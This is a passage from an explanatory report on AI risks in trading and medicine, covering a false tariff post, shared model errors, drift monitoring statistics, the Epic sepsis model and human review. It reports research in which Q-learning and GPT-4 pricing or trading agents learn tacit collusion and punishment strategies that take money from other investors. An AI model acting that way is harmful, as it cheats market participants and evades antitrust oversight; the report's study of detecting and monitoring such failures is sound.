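On 7 April 2025 a false report of a tariff pause moved the whole US stock market. Share prices had been falling since President Trump announced sweeping tariffs the week before. NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market* (2025) traces the report to a morning television interview in which the president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, gave a noncommittal answer about pausing the tariffs for 90 days.

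At about 10:11, an account on X with some 1,100 followers posted that Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause. A minute later, traders were cheering on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. An account with more than 850,000 followers then repeated the claim, and CNBC and Reuters picked it up before the White House denied it. *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause sends markets* (Roberts, 2025) reports that the S&P 500 rose by more than 7% and lost nearly all of that gain. NPR puts the swing in market value between 10:08 and 10:18 at $2.4 trillion. That period starts three minutes before the first post NPR found, so some of the movement may have had another cause.

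The role of algorithms is much less certain here than in 2010. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the headlines triggered high-frequency trading. Market Index's *How a false X post triggered a brief trillion dollar rally* says only that big investors "likely" fuelled the rally and often use programs that scan headlines. Neither account includes order records showing who bought first. People were plainly reacting too, and NPR's account does not mention algorithms.

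The episode still shows how one piece of text can lead thousands of traders to make the same error. A program that checked whether the claim was plausible might not have helped, because Trump did announce a 90-day delay two days later, as PolitiFact notes. A program that waited for the White House to confirm the claim would have avoided the mistake, but would have reacted more slowly than its competitors whenever the news was true.

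### Learning not to compete

Systems can also harm other investors without a sudden crash, by learning to compete less. The best-known demonstration, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), simulated two shops rather than a financial market. Each seller used Q-learning to choose from 15 prices and could see what both had charged in the previous round. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

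The researchers measured the sellers' extra profit on a scale from 0% (the competitive level) to 100% (the monopoly level). Across a wide range of settings, it was 70 to 90%. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. The threat of that punishment made undercutting unprofitable. With four sellers, the extra profit was still 56%.

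Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, asked whether the same could happen in a financial market, where traders see prices but not one another's orders. An example based on their formulas shows the temptation. Two traders know that a share is worth 24 cents more than its market price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by 1 cent.

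| | Shares bought | Price rises by | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 8,000 each | 16 cents | $640 each |
| Both hold back | 6,000 each | 12 cents | $720 each |
| One holds back and the other does not | 6,000 and 9,000 | 15 cents | $540 and $810 |

Both traders do better if each buys only 6,000, but either can gain by buying more while the other keeps to that amount. Ordinary competition should therefore push them back to 8,000 each.

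In the simulation, two Q-learning traders received private information about a new asset in each period. They traded alongside random buyers and sellers, investors who responded only to the price, and a market maker who set that price. Each Q-learning trader chose from 15 order sizes after seeing the asset's value and the previous period's value and price. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and stopped a run only when both traders' strategies had stayed the same for a million periods.

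The learners ended up holding back in markets of every type tested, but for two different reasons.

**Punishment after price moves.** When there was little random trading, a large price move usually meant that someone had traded aggressively. The learners traded cautiously after small moves and aggressively after large ones. To test this, the researchers added an outside order to a settled market. An order 0.25% the size of a learner's usual order changed nothing, but after one of 2.5% or more, both learners traded aggressively in the next period, although neither had abandoned cautious trading first. In the period after that, they still traded aggressively but less so. When the learners could not see the previous price, their extra profit disappeared.

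When random trading was heavy, the learners could tell little about each other from prices, so punishment could not work. They still held back from aggressive trading because they shared a learning bias. If a large order loses money through bad luck, a learner avoids large orders and so doesn't correct its low estimate of them, just as the system in the earlier Q-learning example stopped buying after two losses. If a large order meets good luck instead, the learner keeps placing large orders and soon corrects its estimate. Both learners therefore undervalue aggressive trading. When the researchers forced one of them to trade aggressively for a period, it earned more at the other's expense, but neither changed its behaviour afterwards.

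With little random trading, the learners' profits were about 10% above the competitive level. This figure can't be compared directly with the sellers' 70 to 90%, which uses a different scale. In the table's example, perfect cooperation raises profit by only 12.5%, from $640 to $720. On Calvano and colleagues' scale, the trading algorithms reached about 75%. The extra profit came from the other investors, and prices also became less informative about what the assets were worth. Adding more learning traders generally reduced the effect.

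A compliance officer who examined either learner would find no message, agreement or instruction to collude. Limiting an algorithm's memory might prevent the punishments, but Dou and colleagues warn that it could worsen the learning bias.

### How far the simulations apply to real markets

Calvano and colleagues' sellers typically needed about 850,000 periods of training to settle, or eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. The trading simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At a thousand periods a second, that would take from less than one trading day to more than eight years. Real trading can be that fast, but the simulated learners discover each asset's true value at the end of every period, which real traders can't do in a thousandth of a second.

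Firms could train their systems in advance, and Dou and colleagues note that hedge funds often do so in simulated markets. But cooperation depends on the partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers with new rivals, the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original training time. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites another study in which collusion broke down when the algorithms moved from their training environment to the market. Advance training therefore shortens the learning needed in the market but does not eliminate it.

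Faster algorithms weaken the objection further. Q-learning treats each price as unrelated to the others, so it can't use what it learns about charging $1.99 to evaluate $2.00. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) studies algorithms that use the similarity between nearby prices. It also cites evidence from German petrol stations, where profit margins rose gradually after many stations adopted pricing algorithms. Prices there changed about once an hour, so a million periods would have taken more than a century. If the algorithms did learn to collude, they must have learned much faster than the simulated sellers.

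Language models may need hardly any training to set prices above the competitive level. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that pricing agents built on GPT-4 quickly reached such prices, and that harmless-looking changes to their instructions strongly affected how high the prices went.

A second objection is that the simulated markets are too simple and too uniform. Calvano and colleagues warned that their model was highly stylised and that algorithms of the same type might cooperate more easily. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* adds that there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning for pricing, and that enough random experimentation makes the collusion disappear. But a different market model has produced a similar result. In *AI trading algorithms can make markets less competitive*, Colliard describes work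 with Foucault and Lovo in which market-making algorithms stopped experimenting too soon and settled on uncompetitive prices. Mixing algorithms may not prevent collusion either, since *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) concludes that differences in pricing technology can increase it.

More experimentation may end collusion only after a very long time. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, show that Q-learning sellers without memory should eventually reach competitive prices if they explore enough, but the time this takes grows extremely fast as the sellers put more weight on future profits. A firm also has little reason to run experiments that would reduce its profits.

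Some critics reject the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks, "How can you have secret agreements without agreements?" *Learning to Charge More* (2025) calls collusion genuine when rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, and spurious when the algorithms merely fail to discover that undercutting would be profitable. By that standard, only the punishment strategy is genuine collusion. Brown's objection matters to whether anyone broke the law, because Dou and colleagues say that current antitrust rules focus on communication or shared intent. It matters less to the investors on the other side of the trades, who lose money either way.

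Nobody has yet shown learned collusion between AI traders in a live financial market, but the simulations give regulators a reason to test algorithms together as well as separately. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain firms' algorithms and run them in a copy of the market. The drop in profit when algorithms were paired with new partners suggests that such a test would need the actual competitors. An algorithm that looks harmless alone or with new partners may behave differently with a competitor it has dealt with before.

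### Language models in the same market

Central banks are more worried about language models that react alike. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, announced a simulation to study this (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). Its Innovation Hub is working on it with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank.

The researchers will put language-model agents in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. They want to see how the agents interpret information, divide money between investments and respond to constraints over time. The comparison should help show whether language models' decisions resemble one another more than those of simpler programs do, and what strengthens or weakens the similarity. According to a project poster, the team will also study behaviour under stress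 and test ways of influencing it. BIS still listed the project as ongoing in August 2026, with no results.

For an earlier paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee repeated classic laboratory studies of herding with language models in place of people. The results were partly reassuring, because the models relied mostly on their private information and followed the crowd less than people did. However, they could be led to herd when instructed to maximise profit.

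Agents can also act alike without copying one another. In such experiments, each participant receives a separate private signal, whereas a thousand real agents may read the same headline. If they all run on the same model, they may misread it in the same way. Copying and shared errors therefore need separate tests.

The risk is still mostly in the future. On 1 April 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that firms had not yet deployed agentic tools in ways that threatened the whole system, but that this could change quickly (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*).

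### Circuit breakers and a market-wide switch

Circuit breakers are the main protection that does not depend on any one firm. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. A separate rule, introduced after the flash crash, sets a moving price band for each share. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

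A pause in trading gives people time to find out why prices are moving and gives buyers time to return. In the flash crash, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds at 2:45:28. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. One case cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery, but the pause did interrupt the rapid trading that the selling algorithm was responding to.

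Circuit breakers can stop trading without anyone identifying the faulty system or understanding it, so they are useful against AI failures that nobody has foreseen. But the market-wide rule responds only to falls, so it did not apply when the false tariff post sent prices up. Breakers also do nothing about collusion, which can cost investors money for years without a sudden price move. And they can add to the confusion. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder to value the funds that held those shares. In January 2016, China abandoned a new market-wide breaker after four days because investors appeared to be rushing to sell before it halted trading.

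In a speech on 30 June, *Agents of change* (2026), the Bank of England's Sarah Breeden warned that AI agents could amplify market stress if they respond similarly to the same triggers. She asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She gave no thresholds and did not say who would decide. She also raised the idea of building public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

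If such a guardrail responded only to prices, it would differ little from existing circuit breakers. If it stopped only AI agents, exchanges would need to know which orders came from them, and preferably which underlying model each agent used, because twenty firms might run differently named agents on one supplier's model. Stopping all of them could contain a shared fault, but it could also remove buyers from the market, as trading firms' separate pauses did in 2010. A regulator could reduce that danger by first limiting the agents' order sizes or allowing only trades that shrink their positions.

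### The same miss in every hospital

Diagnostic systems can share errors even though they do not react to one another within seconds. Suppose a model misses a disease in 100 of the 1,000 patients who have it, and the hospital sends those 100 home. If they all go to another hospital that uses the same locked model on the same images, it will miss the disease in all of them again. The second opinion will look like confirmation to the patients, but it will add no new information.

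A different model helps only as far as its errors differ. If each model misses a share m of cases and their misses have correlation r, the share that both miss is:

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

If two diagnostic models each miss 10% of 1,000 patients who have a disease, and their errors are independent, both would miss the same 10 patients. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both would miss the same 55, so the second model would find only 45 of the 100 patients that the first one missed.

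*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and suggests that their errors are often not independent. On one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks from three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models also shared many errors across companies. A hospital that buys the two best products may therefore get less of a second opinion than it expects.

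*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) provides evidence closer to medical diagnosis than those tests, which were not diagnoses. Across 11 datasets of text, images and speech, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues repeatedly found people whom every available model misclassified. Improving one model mostly helped people whom another model already classified correctly. In a further test on photographs of skin conditions, the pattern of shared failures differed by skin colour for the models but not for the human dermatologists. The ten pathology models that de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen tested may also share errors, because all of them strongly encoded which medical centre an image came from.

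Shared errors are also hard to notice. Hospitals often look for problems by comparing their results with neighbouring hospitals' results, but if they all use the same model, they may all miss the same kind of patient and none will stand out. One advantage of a single model is that once someone finds the fault, the maker can correct it everywhere, and hospitals can search their records for similar cases.

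A hospital choosing a second diagnostic system should check how often it catches what the first one misses, as well as how accurate it is overall. The hospital can test both systems on records of past patients whose diagnoses have since been confirmed by later tests. If the first system missed the diagnosis in 40 of those patients, a second system that catches 30 of them is a more useful backup than one that catches 10, even if the one that catches 10 is slightly more accurate overall.

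## Detecting that performance has slipped

A system can get worse without showing any fault. A diagnostic AI still delivers its reports on time and a trading bot still places its orders, but more of them are wrong. To notice the decline, someone has to compare the system's current and past performance, and the data for that comparison are often missing or noisy.

### What monitoring compares

A system's inputs are the easiest thing to compare, because every image or price already passes through the software. An eye clinic can check whether this month's patients are older than those in the approval tests, or whether their images are darker. Outputs, such as the share of patients the device flags, are just as easy to record. Outcomes show directly whether the system was right, but someone must find out the right answer for each case.

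Tracking a system's outputs is a poor substitute for tracking outcomes. Suppose a diagnostic device has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the test clears) of 90%. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the device flags 87 of them and 90 of the other 900, for a total of 177. If its sensitivity falls to 80%, it flags 170. But chance alone typically moves this count by about 12 in either direction, and a slight fall in the number of patients with the disease could cause the same drop.

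When the outcome a model predicts takes a long time to observe, a hospital can check an earlier outcome instead. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* gives the example of a model that predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days. The hospital can track how well the model predicts five-day survival and get a warning more than three weeks sooner. This check could miss a decline if the model still predicts early deaths well but gets worse at predicting later ones.

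### Kinds of drift

The right response to drift depends on what has changed.

| What changes | Example in eye screening | Example in trading |
|---|---|---|
| The cases the system sees (input drift) | A clinic begins to see older patients, more of whom have cataracts | Prices begin to swing twice as much as they did in the training data |
| How common the condition is (prevalence drift) | The disease becomes rarer because patients control their blood sugar better | Sudden price jumps become more common |
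| The link between the data and the right answer (concept drift) | Specialists change their definition of which eyes need treatment | A signal stops predicting prices because other firms now trade on it |

Here x is the data and y is the right answer. Input drift changes P(x), the mix of cases, while P(y | x), the chance of each answer given the data, stays the same. Prevalence drift changes P(y) but not P(x | y), so there are more or fewer people with the disease, but they look the same as before. Concept drift changes P(y | x) itself, so the right answer for the same image can change. Real changes often combine these types of drift.

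Prevalence drift can make a working device look faulty. In the example above, 87 of 177 flags (49%) are correct. If only 1% of patients have the disease, the device correctly flags about 9 people in 1,000 and wrongly flags 99, so only 8% of its flags are correct. It still reads each eye as well as before, but a clinic that tracks only the share of correct flags would see a sharp drop.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and measurements change over time.

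### A test for the inputs

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common way to check whether a measurement such as patients' age has drifted. For every possible age, it compares the share of patients at or below that age in an earlier group with the share in the current group. The largest gap between the two shares is D. With n patients in one group and m in the other, the test raises an alarm if

D > 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

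The number 1.36 sets the false-alarm rate at about 5% when nothing has changed. With 1,000 patients in each group, the limit is 0.061. If 40% of the earlier patients were under 60 but only 32% of the current ones are, D is at least 0.08 and the alarm goes off.

The size of the gap needed to trigger an alarm depends heavily on the amount of data. A small clinic with 100 patients in each group would need a gap of 19 percentage points. A national programme with 100,000 in each would get an alarm at 0.6 points, which is probably too small a change to affect anyone's care.

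Testing many inputs adds false alarms. A clinic that tests 20 measurements every month at the 5% level can expect one false alarm a month, and staff may soon stop investigating. The clinic can cut the false-alarm rate for each test to 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a month to about 5%. But this raises the limit for 1,000 patients to 0.082, so the clinic would miss the eight-point change in age. The test also assumes independent observations, so it would raise far too many alarms if applied to raw trading prices, because each price depends on the one before it.

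An input alarm also doesn't show that the system has become less accurate. If a clinic's new patients are younger and have clearer eyes, the device may do better. In concept drift, the inputs may look the same while the system's answers become wrong. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* for testing separately for changes in the data and loss of performance.

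### A running test on outcomes

Hospitals that do learn the right answers can use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until they cross a limit. The method comes from manufacturing. Suppose a clinic wants to know if its device's sensitivity has fallen from 87% to 80%, so that it misses 20% of patients with the disease instead of 13%. The clinic keeps a score, starting at 0, and updates it for each patient who turns out to have the disease:

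after a miss: new score = old score + 5

after a correct flag: new score = old score − 1, but never below 0

These points balance at a miss rate of one in six, or about 17%. At 13%, the score tends to fall by 0.22 per patient and stays near zero. At 20%, it tends to rise by 0.20 per patient. The clinic investigates when the score reaches its limit. Four misses in a row would reach a limit of 20, and so would a longer run in which the miss rate is only somewhat too high.

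The choice of limit trades false alarms against delay. The figures below are averages, counted in patients who have the disease.

| Limit | Patients until a false alarm, at 87% sensitivity | Patients until a true alarm, at 80% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 230 | 56 |
| 25 | 430 | 77 |
| 30 | 780 | 100 |

A clinic that sees 50 patients with the disease each month and uses a limit of 30 would notice the fall after about two months and have a false alarm roughly every 16 months. Raising the limit from 20 to 30 makes false alarms less than a third as frequent and delays a true alarm by less than a month, so the higher limit looks better unless each miss is very dangerous. If the investigation leads to an update, the maker still needs any approval the rules require for the change.

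### How many patients a clinic needs

A clinic may prefer to run one test on a fixed number of patients. The 87% in these examples is close to LumineticsCore's sensitivity in its main trial. Suppose the clinic accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a fall to 80%. The number of patients with the disease it needs is

n = ((1.645 × √(0.87 × 0.13) + 0.84 × √(0.80 × 0.20)) / (0.87 − 0.80))² ≈ 162

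The 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate, and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The denominator matters most, because halving the fall that the clinic wants to detect roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

The clinic doesn't know in advance who has the disease, so it has to examine many others too. If 10% of patients have the disease, it must fully examine about 1,620 people to find 162 cases. If 1% have it, it must examine about 16,200. A clinic that screens 1,000 people a month would take about 16 months to see that many, even if it could examine them all.

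More accurate devices can be harder to monitor. A fall in sensitivity from 99% to 98% doubles the number of missed cases, but detecting the fall at the same error rates takes about 790 patients with the disease.

### The patients whom nobody examines

A clinic that fully examines only the people its device flags cannot measure the device's sensitivity, because it never finds the cases the device misses. Suppose the device used to flag 87 of every 100 people with the disease and now flags only 80. Its sensitivity appears to be 100% both before and after the drop, because the clinic knows only about the cases the device flagged. The only sign of the decline is that specialists confirm 80 cases instead of 87, which is within the normal variation from month to month.

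Reports of harm do little to show that performance has slipped, because by the time a patient whose disease was missed has symptoms, the doctor may not connect the illness with an old screening result. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, expect such reports to be insufficient for monitoring software that would clear chest X-rays by itself. UK law does not yet allow this, because a person must sign off each report. Radiology departments normally check quality by looking for disagreements between readers, which they cannot do if no radiologist reads the image. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the software classifies as normal.

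A random audit works because each person in it stands for a known number of others. Suppose the eye-screening device checks 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 have the disease. It flags 870 of them and clears the other 130, along with 8,100 healthy people. The clinic then picks a tenth of the cleared patients at random and gives those 823 people a full examination. On average, it finds 13 with the disease. Each of them represents ten, so the clinic estimates that the device missed 130 people and calculates:

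estimated sensitivity = 870 / (870 + 13 × 10) = 87%

If the true sensitivity falls to 80%, the audit finds about 20 missed cases instead of 13. Chance often moves a count of 13 by about four, so one audit of this size could easily fail to detect the change. Because missed cases are rare among cleared patients, the clinic would have to audit about 1,600 of them to detect the change at the error rates used above.

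The clinic can learn more from each examination by examining a larger share of the patients whose scores fell just short of the device's threshold, since misses are probably more frequent among them. It might examine half of those patients and a twentieth of the rest, then count each miss in the first group as 2 and each miss in the second as 20. Staff must still choose patients at random within each group, because if they examine only those who complain or are easy to call back, nobody knows how many others each one represents.

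The errors a clinic finds also depend on how it checks its patients. Rereading an X-ray can reveal only what is visible on it, while a CT scan might show a tumour that no reader could have seen on the X-ray. The clinic can also check whether the software had cleared patients who were diagnosed later. This costs little and catches some misses that rereading would not, but it may take years. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* includes late diagnoses and false negatives in its plan for meeting the Act's monitoring duty, alongside checks on inputs, outputs and how often doctors override the system.

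### Profit as evidence

A trading firm sees the result of every trade, but each profit or loss depends on luck as well as on the quality of the strategy. Over short periods, luck usually has a much larger effect.

Traders often measure a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, its average return above that of a safe investment divided by the volatility of its returns. A strategy that beats the safe investment by 10% a year on average, with a volatility of 10%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1. Even if nothing is wrong, it will do worse than the safe investment in about one year in six. A strategy with a ratio of 0 will do better than the safe investment in half of all years.

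With the same error rates as in the medical example, the time needed to tell a working strategy from one with a ratio of 0 is

years = ((1.645 + 0.84) / Sharpe ratio)²

For a ratio of 1, this gives about 6.2 years. Looking at the results more often doesn't shorten that time. With 252 trading days in a year, the ratio for a single day is only 1/√252, or 0.063, so the firm needs about 1,560 daily results, which still takes 6.2 years. By then the market will probably have changed, and an adaptive system will have changed with it.

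The formula gives shorter times for better strategies. A ratio of 3 takes about eight months, and a ratio of 10 takes about 16 trading days. A fast market maker might reach a ratio of 10 by making a tiny profit on each of many trades. But the formula assumes that returns are independent and follow a bell curve. A strategy that earns a little almost every day and occasionally loses a large amount, as Byrd's spoofing agent did, can look excellent until the first large loss.

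Fast feedback is therefore not always informative. The trading firm learns the result of every trade, but a single result is weak evidence of whether the bot's performance has slipped. The eye clinic can check the AI's diagnosis for only a minority of patients, but each check shows clearly whether the diagnosis was right.

The firm can detect a decline faster by checking the parts of its system separately, although FMSB warns that a model's complexity or a lack of expertise could make underperformance harder to detect. Suppose a model once forecast the direction of the next price move correctly 52% of the time, and the firm wants to know if this has fallen to 50%. At the same error rates, the firm needs about 3,900 forecasts, which a model making one forecast a second produces in a little over an hour. It would need more if the forecasts overlap, because several of them would then depend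 on the same price move. Accurate forecasts don't guarantee a profit, since the cost of trading on them may have risen.

Firms can't wait six years to act on losses, so many use loss limits. Reaching a limit doesn't show whether the strategy has failed, and sometimes the limit will stop a good strategy after a run of bad luck.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Poor performance can go unnoticed for a long time even when the outcomes are on record, as happened with one of the most widely used prediction tools in American hospitals. Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of patient-record software, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high.

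In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults in the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They used the records to determine who had developed sepsis, and compared this with the scores the model had produced beforehand.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The model scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while Epic's own figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert level the researchers tested, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who developed sepsis. Alerts are most useful before doctors begin treatment, but the model flagged just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

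Part of the gap between the two sets of figures came from the definition of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers called these imprecise but said Epic's analysis was not wrong in itself. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites scores from later tests elsewhere that range from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

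The model may have been weak from the start, so these results don't show that it had drifted. Either way, any of the hospitals could have found the problem earlier. Unlike an eye clinic, a hospital keeps observing the patients its software doesn't flag, and their records usually show within days whether they developed sepsis.

#### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The old version kept running silently on the same patients, and the new one did better on every measure at every site. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one between 0.82 and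 0.92.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the new version (0.5 is guessing) | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert level that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who develop sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because the model had no usable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second row shows the risk of copying another hospital's settings. If Michigan used Emory's alert level of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. The last row makes the results less impressive. The model can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases amounts to only about 42% of all cases.

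Both versions' measured accuracy also depends on how doctors respond to their alerts. Successful treatment can make correct alerts look false, as in the earlier example of 100 sepsis patients. In a simulation based on a published model, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* found that this effect alone cut measured accuracy significantly. Wong and colleagues point to an opposite effect. Their definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. An alert can prompt those orders, which help it count as correct. The rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small.

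A silent run avoids both problems. For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version at the Mass General Brigham hospitals for about six months without showing its scores to clinicians. They calculated its accuracy every week and found no drift, but the figure was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used. A hospital that changed its definition between checks could therefore mistake the resulting difference for a large improvement or decline in the model.

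By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to figures from Epic that Wong and colleagues cite. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study.

### How many hospitals check

In a national survey of American hospitals, 71% said they used predictive AI within their patient record systems (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). Of those, 79% reported evaluating or monitoring at least some of their models after putting them into use, and 58% reported doing so for all or most. Another 18% did not know whether they had done so for any.

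These figures probably overstate how closely hospitals monitor their models. The survey counted any evaluation after launch, so a hospital that had checked a model once could give the same answer as one that checked weekly. Only 51% of hospitals responded, and although the researchers adjusted for differences such as size, hospitals that neglect their software may also be less likely to respond.

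Based on interviews, *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* found that most institutions used improvised monitoring methods. The chief medical informatics officer of a large academic hospital recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the hospital had begun with annual checks. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* reports that monitoring in radiology often consists of informal user feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm. An annual check would find a model that was poor from the start, but a fault that began just after one check could continue for a year.

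Hospitals also have more AI to monitor. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. Its most common use is to write notes from conversations between doctors and patients. There is no single correct version of a note to compare it with, so the tests described above don't apply until someone decides what counts as an error.

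Stanford Health Care has one of the more developed monitoring systems. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes its checks on whether the software is running properly, whether it is still accurate, and whether it still benefits patients and clinicians. Each tool has a plan that sets out what staff will measure and when, who must act if the numbers change, and what that person should do. Naming the person and the action in advance is a sensible way to avoid what happened at Knight and Citigroup, where staff received warnings but did not act on them in time. Keyes and colleagues acknowledge, however, that hospitals with limited resources may struggle with the cost. Chang and colleagues found that small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to check their models' accuracy on their own patients, so the hospitals that most need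 outside help with monitoring may also be the least likely to notice a problem.

### The FDA's view of performance in use

Sandalow, Adams and Loud (2025), in *FDA Oversight*, explain that the FDA relies mainly on review before sale and has few ways to track drift afterwards. It can order makers of certain moderate- and high-risk devices to study how those devices perform in use. But most AI devices reach the market because their makers show that they are similar to an existing product, and those makers are less often required to keep monitoring them. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

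The FDA relies mainly on a database of reported malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Many incidents are never reported, and the database is better suited to detecting sudden failures than a slow loss of accuracy. A user would not notice a malfunction if a device's sensitivity fell from 87% to 80%, and no single missed patient would prove that the rate had changed.

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. It was especially interested in methods that clinics already use on a large scale to find and correct changes over time. At a meeting in November 2024, the agency's digital health advisers had discussed a central database or registry for generative AI devices, but they expected it to be difficult to set up across so many different health systems.

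In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. Goodman and Morgan, two researchers at the University of Maryland, expect many generative tools that suggest diagnoses to reach clinics without FDA vetting as a result. In *After FDA’s pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research* (2026), they compare the person overseeing an autonomous medical system to a school principal who learns of a problem only when a student arrives at the office.

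A shared registry would help most with rare diseases. At a prevalence of 1%, ten hospitals could split the 16,200 full examinations and do 1,620 each. But pooling the results could hide a fault at one hospital, and the performance of Epic's model varied a great deal between hospitals. The registry would therefore also need to report each hospital's results separately, although these would take much longer to show a change.

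## What human reviewers catch and miss

Many firms, hospitals and rules rely on a person to check a system's decisions before they do harm. Reviewers correct some wrong decisions but add errors by overturning some that were right.

### When review helps

Suppose a system makes 2,000 decisions a day and 1% of them are wrong. A reviewer catches half of the 20 errors but also overturns 2% of the 1,980 correct decisions. Ten errors remain and the reviewer adds about 40, so there are about 50 wrong decisions instead of 20.

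Let e be the share of decisions that the system gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct decisions that the reviewer overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

f × (1 − e) < c × e

The left side is the errors added and the right side is the errors caught, both as shares of all decisions. For a reviewer who catches half of all errors, the break-even points are:

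| Share of the system's decisions that are wrong | Correct decisions the reviewer can overturn before review does harm |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 18 |
| 5% | 1 in 38 |
| 1% | 1 in 198 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,998 |

The reviewer in the example would help if the system were wrong more than about 3.8% of the time. If engineers then cut the system's error rate to 1%, the same reviewer would do more harm than good, even with unchanged accuracy. The workload makes mistakes likely, because someone who checks 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each.

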